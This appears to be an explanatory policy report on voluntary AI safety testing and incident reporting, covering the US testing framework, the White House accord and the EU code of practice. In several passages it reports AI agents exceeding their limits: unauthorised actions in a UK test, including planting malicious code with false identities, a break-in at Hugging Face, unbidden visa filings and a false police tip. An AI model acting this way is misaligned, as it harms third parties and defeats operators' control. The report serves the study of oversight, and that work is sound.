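# Voluntary participation in shared safety testing and incident reporting by AI developers

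## What it means for a developer to take part

Pre-release testing means having an outside body examine an AI model before the company that built it releases it. Incident reporting means notifying an authority, or a body that several companies share, when a model has caused serious harm, come close to causing it, or escaped the limits its operators set. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do both largely by choice. They made public promises along these lines at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian opinion article of November 2026, points out that no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed laws that do.

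A scheme is a standing arrangement for testing or reporting that more than one developer can join. A participant is a developer that has signed, declared or filed under a scheme and has not left it. A participant's obligations, whom it owes them to, and when they begin all depend on how it joined.

### Who runs the tests and who gets the reports

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car testing. The US road-safety regulator crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. Nobody in the United States routinely does the equivalent for AI models, and outside testers have access because the developer grants it.

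Some of those testers work for governments. The US government's testers work at a small centre in the Commerce Department. It was called CAISI until 2026, when the Trump administration, which prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, renamed it CAISSI. Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gets. Delo gives $15 million for the American centre and nearly $90 million for the British one. UK AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

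Independent evaluators are private organisations that a developer invites to assess its models. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on what each assessment needs, the evaluators may get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk with the engineers.

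The developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to tell one another about exploitable flaws, attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models (the most capable ones), and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how members use the agreement were unclear.

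A UK AISI test from July 2026 illustrates what outsiders can find. The institute gave advanced AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) a cybersecurity challenge, with the internet connected and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorised actions in the real world. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, uses the episode to argue that a failure one party discovers may matter to several others, since a developer, a foreign evaluator, a cloud provider and a customer can all share one system. Rival developers can also benefit, because reading about the false identities lets them check their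 own agents for the same behaviour before it affects anyone.

Incident reports work in a similar way, except that the event has already happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment, and it considers reports from users and victims as well as companies. Reporting an event does not prevent it, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. Reports are useful for limiting further harm and showing which controls are weak, and much of that benefit goes to people other than the one who reports.

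In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill out a practice copy of a US government form had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, none of which the department processed. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that one strange event like this is easy to dismiss, while a collection of them can show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming-looking events rarely lead to anything serious. A week after the disclosure, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) named such events "control incidents" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises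 the limits its operator imposed. A near-miss stops short of that but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

### One developer from start to finish

Suppose a fictional company called Tarn has trained its first large model and is considering whether to join a fictional testing and reporting scheme.

Tarn has to be eligible. The scheme admits any developer that has trained a model using more than a stated amount of computation, and Tarn has done so. A measured level like this is called a threshold, and it can also be based on revenue or a capability shown in a test. Real schemes sometimes have no such definite criterion. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September 2026.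 Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, cites an official as saying that others may be able to join later.

In March Tarn makes its declaration, the formal statement by which it chooses to come under the scheme's rules, but it may not have any duties yet. Those could begin on signature, ninety days later, or when Tarn lodges its first safety document. If the scheme has a minimum participation clause, they begin for everybody only once a stated number of developers has joined. The gap between signing and having duties can be long. White House officials and the signatories of the September accord met on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, to set dates for some of its steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates: an internal team and an external auditor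 by 31 December, minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and a first meeting of a board committee, which the companies "will aim" to hold by 31 January as well. As of 4 December, none of these dates has arrived.

Tarn then carries out its agreement by giving its next model to the testers and sending in a report when something goes wrong. A general agreement may not settle what happens in a particular case. UK AISI already had its voluntary agreements in September 2026, when press reports indicated that it would not receive new OpenAI and Anthropic models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. The developers may not have made the decision themselves. The White House had reportedly asked them to hold the models back, and it dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph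 story cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. A developer can thus be willing to carry out its agreement and still come under pressure from a third party not to.

Two years later, Tarn has a new owner who wants to leave the scheme. The scheme's exit rules should specify how much notice Tarn must give, what happens to the material testers already hold, and whether Tarn must still report an incident that occurred in its last weeks as a participant if it discovers the incident only after leaving. Such a delay is realistic. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic did not notice until late September.

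Suppose instead that Tarn stays, finds in November that one of its agents has broken into a supplier's system, and keeps quiet until spring. The scheme might provide for a fine, expulsion, public naming, or the loss of a safe harbour (protection from liability or penalty for those who meet stated conditions), or it might provide for no consequence at all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions, two of them in European Union law, that state both a deadline for reporting an incident and a consequence for failing to report.

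### Signing, filing and crossing a threshold

A developer that signs a text takes on only the duties it sets out. A developer that files submits a document, such as a description of its safety procedures, and the duties or protections apply to that document. A developer that crosses a threshold, by training a large enough model or earning enough money, is subject to the rules whether or not it consents to them or knows about them.

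Voluntary commitments and legal duties can overlap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a separate code of practice explains how signatories should do so. A developer of such a model that doesn't sign isn't bound by the code but must still report serious incidents.

California's SB 53 requires the developer of a frontier model, which the statute defines by training compute, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that much depends on how the law defines such an incident. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its own developer can count even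 without an injury, if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The visa applications hurt nobody, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model deceived Anthropic, so they seem to fall outside California's requirement. They fit the federal agencies' definition of a control incident quite well, but reporting to those agencies is voluntary.

Every participant in a filing scheme has a first filing, which is the first document it submits, and the term matters where duties or protections start on that date. If Tarn submits its safety procedures on 1 June and the scheme protects candid reports from then on, Tarn's protection starts that day, whatever other companies have done. A first-filer rule is different because it gives a benefit to whoever reports first. Competition authorities use one against cartels, where the first member to confess can escape punishment and the others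 cannot count on doing so.

### What "voluntary" describes

People use the word for at least three different freedoms, and a scheme can grant one without the others.

Signing the European code of practice is voluntary, although the statutory duty behind it is compulsory. Under the White House accord, keeping the commitments is voluntary even for developers that have signed. Rugaber and colleagues describe the commitments as voluntary steps, Trump called the accord "morally binding", and as of early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Independent evaluation is the clearest case of developers being free to leave. As the Associated Press observed, they can limit evaluators' access and dispense with them, so an evaluator that finds something unwelcome has some reason to worry that it won't be invited back the next year.

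Organisations do not sign or formally join the federal agencies' October 2026 practices. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask organisations to meet their existing legal duties, such as cybersecurity reports to CISA, and also to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses.

The word "mandatory" needs the same care. Also in October, the White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that disclosing and remedying incidents was a national security obligation and no longer voluntary. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, reported that the statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty. A company that ignored it would have faced real consequences for defying the White House, but nobody could have said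 in advance what they would be.

### Why join, and why stay out

The most obvious reason to join is to hear about other developers' failures while there is still time to change one's own model. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much early warning members of the existing schemes get, because the Frontier Model Forum has published little about how its agreement is used.

Developers also take part to gain credibility, which was probably OpenAI's most pressing reason in late 2026. It brought in its four evaluators after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and it said that public reports by independent assessors would give people a clearer view of how laboratories manage risk. How much credibility a developer gains depends on who does the testing. Passing a test at CAISI gives it little to show the public, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research and, according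 to former officials who spoke to the Associated Press, its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

However, testing can delay a release, and a finished model earns nothing while it waits for a tester. Developers also risk exposing secrets, because a useful test requires the access they least want to give (source code, training data, unreleased models). The same fear tends to discourage them from reporting incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting.

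The law can both discourage and encourage incident reporting. A good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. This legal risk is already real, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, citing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The usual answer is a safe harbour for those who report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes liability protection or "good faith" credit with regulators for firms that disclose near-misses, and EU aviation law already combines compulsory reporting with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports. Officials from the Super Intelligence Force also urged agencies in November to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according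 to Bloomberg's source. But restraint by federal agencies would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

The last objection is that rivals may stay out. Tarn would then bear the delay and the exposure while they sell their models and read whatever the testers publish about Tarn's. This gives even a developer that supports the scheme a reason to stay out, which is why a minimum participation clause can make joining easier.

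### The kinds of evidence

The text of a scheme can show what a developer promised, from when, and what happens if it fails, but not whether the developer kept the promise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses reporting arrangements by five criteria. A reader can check four of them largely against rules and documents: an official channel, a formal obligation, coverage of near-misses, and arrangements for sharing. The fifth, published records of specific incidents that officials received or handled, requires evidence of what happened in practice. The text of a scheme is not always public. The US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026, under an executive order from that June, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not published the framework.

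Mathematical models show when a developer benefits from joining and when a sanction is large enough to be effective, but they rest on assumptions about costs and rivals that still need checking. Other industries have decades of results from real schemes, though a near-miss on an airline is a different sort of event from one involving a language model. Studies of companies' past promises come closest to measuring performance, but they cover only what the companies made public.

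The dates of the 2026 incidents show how long a developer took to notice a problem and disclose it. Counts are much weaker evidence. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security vendor writes that four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour between July and October, but counts over 80 himself. Even an agreed count would not give a rate. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains that if reports double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting and reporting more failures, or companies may have deployed twice as many systems. Crashes of self-driving cars can be divided by miles driven, but most AI has no comparable figure. Tests can give a rate, such as UK AISI's 10 bad runs out of 122, but UK AISI got that result with safeguards switched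 off, so it is weak evidence about products in ordinary use.

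## The US federal testing framework and the White House accord

Since 2024 the US federal government has made three kinds of arrangement with AI developers about safety testing and oversight: agreements with individual companies, a testing framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, and an accord that six companies signed that September. Not every company takes part in all three. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but the government did not name them in either of its two main announcements of testing agreements.

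### Agreements with individual developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department centre that later became CAISI. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which normally records what two parties intend to do without legally binding them. According to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the announcement from the institute's parent body, NIST, the agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, though nothing in the announcement indicates that it could require the companies to make them.

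OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement, writing that it was "important that this happens at the national level". In *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, TechRepublic interpreted this as a dig at SB 1047, a California safety bill then awaiting the governor's decision. The bill would have penalized developers that violated its rules, whereas a developer could go back on a voluntary memorandum without penalty.

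The agreements have outlasted the policy they came from, which is some evidence that voluntary arrangements can last. In 2024 NIST presented them as building on President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The centre kept working under its new name. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the renegotiated agreements as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both official announcements only summarise the agreements, so an outsider cannot tell what the renegotiation changed.

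The second announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes in more detail what developers hand over. They often supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want these versions because when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, they learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not break this number down by company or compare it with how many models the companies released, so it does not show that every important model was tested.

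The exit terms matter because a developer that left after two years would leave behind test results from models without their safeguards, and possibly copies of those models. Staff at several agencies might have seen this material. Neither announcement mentions a notice period, an expiry date or a rule about what the government keeps. NIST describes the agreements as flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI, which might mean that either side can leave easily, or only that the two sides can change what they test.

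### The order of 2 June, step by step

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about the government's own cyber defences, but Section 3 covers testing developers' models. It gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a way of measuring models and a framework for getting access to them. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the group, while the Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role. The order does not mention CAISI, although four weeks earlier NIST had described the centre as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing.

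The agencies must first develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because only cyber capabilities count, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a pathogen would fall outside the definition. A developer could check a threshold based on training compute or revenue against its own records, but it would need the government's classified test to know whether its model meets this one. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that analysed the order for its clients, warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify.

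The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. It is slightly unclear whether this determination covers the threshold, the labelling of a particular model, or both, because the sentence that gives him this power follows a clause about setting the threshold. Ropes & Gray describe the NSA as a gatekeeper, and the lobbying firm BGR similarly says that the NSA director makes the final determination of what counts as a covered model. On any of these readings, an intelligence agency has the decisive role, rather than the civilian standards body one might have expected. Ropes & Gray point out that this could put off foreign developers, whose home governments may object to their submitting models to a US signals intelligence agency.

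The framework then lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, but the developer doesn't have to ask. Section 3 has no procedure for a developer that doesn't participate, though it also doesn't stop the NSA from testing a model already on sale to the public.

If a model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Press accounts often leave out the trusted partners. CBS News, for example, described the order as asking for access up to 30 days before companies release their models, which most readers would take to mean release to the public. But the 30 days run back from an earlier event, when selected organisations get the model ahead of everyone else. (The word "other" suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner too,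 and simply goes first.)

Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer from the previous section, plans to give its new model to some hospitals and banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order's wording, government access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public release. Under the common press version, it would begin on 2 October, a day after the hospitals and banks got the model. The earlier date lets testers find a serious problem before any outside organisation depends on the system.

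The order's wording leaves developers some room to improvise, and perhaps to evade it. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could comply by granting access for three days. The date depends on the developer's plans, which can change. The order does not specify how the period would run if a company skipped the trusted partners and released straight to the public, or whether the government's access continues once the partners have the model.

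The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and elsewhere the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get better defensive tools. Early access is meant to let defenders use a powerful model to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have it. It also gives some companies the best models before their competitors get them, and Ropes & Gray expect the choice of partners to have significant competitive effects. The order does not specify who decides if Tarn wants a customer on the list and the government doesn't.

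Finally, under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This prevents officials from using section 3 as their authority for a licensing system. People who describe the order as barring mandatory licensing have this provision in mind, but it doesn't stop Congress from creating a licensing system, and members of Congress have introduced bills for mandatory review. This president or the next could also sign a different order.

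A test result therefore has no automatic effect. If the NSA found on day 20 that Tarn's model could hack into power stations, section 3 would not authorize the agency to delay the release. The NSA could tell Tarn about the finding, ask it to wait, and perhaps pressure Tarn in other ways.

### What the May draft would have changed

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. According to BGR's comparison of the two texts, the draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access before release to trusted partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The other notable difference is that the draft had the lead agencies consult the director of NIST directly, while the signed order routes this through the commerce secretary.

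The shorter period makes it easier for developers to join. A developer that expected a rival to release a comparable model within weeks would be reluctant to hold its own back for three months, and the order offers nothing in return for the delay. But testers have less time, and a month is not long for studying what a model can do over long tasks. The framework is voluntary, so neither period was ever a legal minimum, and a developer that wanted a 90-day test could presumably still arrange one with CAISI.

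Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to the vice president, called the cut a minor win for the technology industry. He thought the order was otherwise substantially the same as the drafts, and that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory. Ropes & Gray describes how this could happen without a new law. If most large developers submit their models, people can come to expect it of a careful company, and a developer that stays out may face informal pressure or damage to its reputation.

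### What a participant gets, and what it doesn't

The order contains no safe harbour for developers that submit a model. It mentions confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections for the models, but leaves the details to the framework. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. If an official leaked Tarn's model, Tarn could not sue under the order and would need a separate contract or statute. Ropes & Gray advise developers to study the protective terms before opting in.

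Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise criminal enforcement against people who use AI, including AI agents, to access computer systems unlawfully. The provision is presumably aimed mainly at criminals who use AI as a tool, but Ropes & Gray think it also matters to companies whose agents exceed their authorised access. The order has no exception for a company that voluntarily reports its own agent.

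The order also does not create a system for incident reports. Its nearest equivalent is a cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the Treasury was to set up within 30 days with companies that chose to cooperate. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It would cover a flaw that an AI model found in a bank's software, but not obviously a report of how the model escaped its operator's limits, even though other developers might learn more from that report. A 2015 federal law on sharing cybersecurity information may give participants some protection from antitrust and other liability. Ropes & Gray cautions that companies should confirm the law covers what they share, and that the data might later be subpoenaed.

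### How the framework has run

The agencies met their deadline. Semafor reported that the framework was complete by 1 August, according to a White House official, and that the administration would brief companies on it a few days later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that briefing. This is a little surprising, since the order directed the agencies to "design a voluntary framework with AI developers", though the companies may have contributed ideas earlier. People familiar with the plans expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

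Four months later, the framework is still unpublished. CBS News found in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even disclose that a company had taken part. The public therefore relies on what companies choose to disclose about their participation. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, its most powerful model at the time, and that the process had been "productive". His statement is good evidence that at least one developer used the framework, but it doesn't show what the government tested, what it found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. If another developer declined to submit a model, or submitted one and ignored the findings, the public might not know.

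Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

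CAISI, renamed CAISSI in the autumn, meanwhile had a bad year. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that its new director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, was out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned after a few months. By November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. The Associated Press also reported staff departures. The centre's $10 million budget would be modest for its job even if the organisation were stable.

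In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may lobby for a stronger examiner because a pass from a respected one is more valuable.

Critics of the centre's new informal line to the White House told Associated Press that officials might soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both predictions are hard to test because no reports are coming out.

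The centre's task is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests check the end result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, but an agent can get that right and still make a serious mistake on the way. Testers find such mistakes only by going through every step the agent took. That takes a lot of work for each model, and the centre is very small.

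### The case for confidentiality and the case against

There are decent reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers hand over unreleased products, and few would if rivals could read the results. Publishing a detailed cyber test could show attackers which methods work, and would let developers train models on the questions or keep scores just under the threshold. Classified testing also lets the government use what it knows about real adversaries' techniques, which it couldn't put in a public test.

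One objection to classifying the framework is that a developer that wasn't at the August briefing has to decide whether to join without knowing the terms, as Semafor pointed out at the time. This mostly affects smaller and newer companies. Classification also rules out the usual public comment process, in which outsiders can point out mistakes in a proposed standard. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework, told CBS News that people have a right to know how the government interprets the law on these questions.

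These arguments mostly concern different documents, so they conflict less than they seem to. The reasons for secrecy apply to the benchmark, the threshold and the results for individual models. They are much weaker for the framework's basic terms, such as who can join, how long a review lasts, how the government protects a model and how a developer withdraws. For example, knowing a notice period would not help an attacker. The June order requires a classified benchmarking process but has no such requirement for the framework. The administration may also have reasons for withholding the terms, but it has not given them publicly. The White House did not respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News.

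### The accord of 29 September

The one-page accord, titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about how companies supervise themselves. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Several other executives came to the White House that day but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Their reasons are not public. Some of their companies may not consider themselves frontier developers, though that would be strange for Microsoft, which had agreed in May to have its models tested.

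Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the four commitments, which the document calls layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or otherwise access technical systems in unintended ways.
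2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection systems function as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

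The outside audit in the third commitment is the closest the accord comes to shared safety testing, but it falls short. The auditor examines the company's controls, not the model. An auditor could confirm that Tarn's alarm goes off whenever an agent leaves its permitted network, but never learn what the agent could do once it had left. The commitment also doesn't tie the audit to a model's release date. Under the fourth commitment, the auditor reports to the board committee, and neither newspaper's account mentions a requirement to share the findings, or any incidents, with the government, other developers or the public. A company that discovered its model had broken into someone's system could meet all four commitments by fixing the cause and informing its board.

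The government does not appoint a common auditor and the accord specifies no testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside evaluators might satisfy the third commitment, but there is no standard yet for judging that. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which raises antitrust questions because they are competitors. According to Hindustan Times, the document also leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law over time.

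Neither account mentions any consequences for breaking the accord. It is not legally enforceable, and it contains no fines, complaints procedure or provision for expelling a signatory. Zuckerberg's description of it as a starting point for industry-wide standards seems closer to the text than Trump's "almost like a constitution", since courts normally enforce a constitution.

In early October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that now deals with the signatories. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. In his announcement, Trump assigned it to coordinate the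 federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to deal with companies, consumers and others. He did not list checking compliance with the accord among its tasks.

### The dates set in December

The accord had no timetable until the meeting of 3 December. CNA quotes the White House statement issued afterwards, which is firmer about some dates than others. The companies "agreed" to the steps due by 31 December 2026, which include setting up the team, hiring the auditor and announcing a process for implementing internal controls. They "committed" to the minimum standards due by 31 January 2027, but only "will aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by then.

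None of the verbs creates a legal duty, so the choice of verb should not be given too much weight. Still, the softest wording is used for the board meeting, which would show whether the other parts are working.

The order of the dates is also a bit awkward, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The first auditors may have to start without agreed standards to audit against. A board committee that met on or before 31 January would be reviewing compliance with standards that were new or unfinished. It could confirm that the company had hired people and written procedures, but evidence that the controls catch misbehaving models would have to come later, and the statement sets no date for a second review.

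Outsiders can easily verify some of these steps, such as the public announcement of a control process. They can verify that a company has hired an auditor only if the company or the auditor discloses it, and a private board meeting is even harder to verify. CNA reports no promise to publish the auditors' names or findings, and no consequence for a company that misses a deadline.

### What the texts leave open about joining and leaving

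Neither the June order nor the accord, as the press has described it, deals with participation the way a treaty or commercial contract would. The government's secret framework may answer some of these questions for the companies that have read it.

| Question | June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join? | "AI developers", with no further criterion | Companies that develop and deploy frontier models; no known procedure for new signatories |
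| What counts as joining? | Unclear: possibly a signature, possibly just submitting a model | An executive's signature |
| When do duties begin? | No date | No date in the accord; first deadlines came in December |
| Does joining cover later models? | Unclear | Apparently yes, since the controls apply to a company's models generally |
| How does a participant leave? | No procedure | No known procedure |
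| What happens to material already shared? | Protections to be negotiated | No known rule |
| What happens if a participant doesn't comply? | No penalty | No penalty |

The second and fourth questions matter most for the testing framework. Suppose Tarn submits one model in September and releases its successor in March without telling the government. Tarn has broken its word if submitting a model makes it a participant from then on, but not if each submission stands alone. The order supports either reading. Neither side has to disclose who takes part, so Tarn could stop in March without anyone announcing it.

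The six signatures on the accord are public, so a company that openly renounced it would make headlines. A company could also leave without announcing it, for example by letting its auditor's contract lapse or by giving the auditor less access each year, and the accord has no test for when this amounts to leaving. If Tarn's chief executive signs and then resigns, the successor inherits a promise that was only morally binding, and may see it as the predecessor's personal commitment.

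The government can also withdraw, because a president can revoke an executive order at any time, as Trump did with Biden's, and the June order gives developers no right to object. A company that had planned its releases around government testing would then need a separate agreement to continue the testing. The agreements that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have with CAISI may be enough, depending on their exit terms, which are not public.

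## The European code of practice and international reporting

The European Union has publicly answered most of the questions about joining and leaving that the American texts leave open. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one optional way to carry out the duties that the AI Act places on any company with a general-purpose AI model on the European market.

### What the code adds to the law

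Article 53 of the Act applies to all general-purpose models and deals mainly with documentation and copyright. Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they match or exceed the most advanced models available. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

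Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers testing and incident reports, and applies only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk.

It is somewhat unclear what signing the code commits a developer to. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the chapter's incident rules as binding obligations that developers accept. The Commission says the code imposes no obligations and only helps developers meet the ones they already have. Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer from earlier sections, signs the code and then files an incident report three days after the code's deadline. On the Commission's view, Tarn has broken the law only if it also failed in its duty to report under the Act. But the Commission has also said it will focus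 on whether signatories adhere to the code, so it would probably ask about the late report.

CSET writes that the code carries a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a developer following it complies with the Act. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious, stating that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The code is therefore weaker than a safe harbour, because it gives signatories an easier way to show compliance but no immunity if they turn out not to comply.

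The chapter also gives limited reassurance to developers that report incidents. Signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and EU confidentiality rules cover what they send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This should make engineers less nervous about reporting, but it might not stop an American prosecutor from using the same facts if they became known some other way.

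### Signing, signing in part and leaving

Any current or prospective developer of a general-purpose model may sign the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, signs a form and emails it to the AI Office. There is no deadline, though the Commission asked existing developers to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for these models began.

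A developer can also leave out chapters of the code. It then can't use the code to show compliance on those subjects, but its legal duties stay the same. Developers with no systemic-risk model can still sign up to the safety chapter if they specify which of their models it will cover.

A signatory may withdraw "at any time". The FAQ mentions no notice period, but for most purposes this matters little, because a developer that withdraws from the code is still subject to the Act. If Tarn's new owner withdrew on a Monday and on Tuesday discovered a serious incident from the month before, Tarn would still have to report it. This legal duty addresses one of the harder problems of a purely voluntary scheme, where a company can leave just before it has something embarrassing to disclose.

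The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version, which suggests that an old signature does not carry over automatically. The FAQ does not explain what status a developer has if it signed the old version but declines to sign the new one.

### What a developer must show if it doesn't sign

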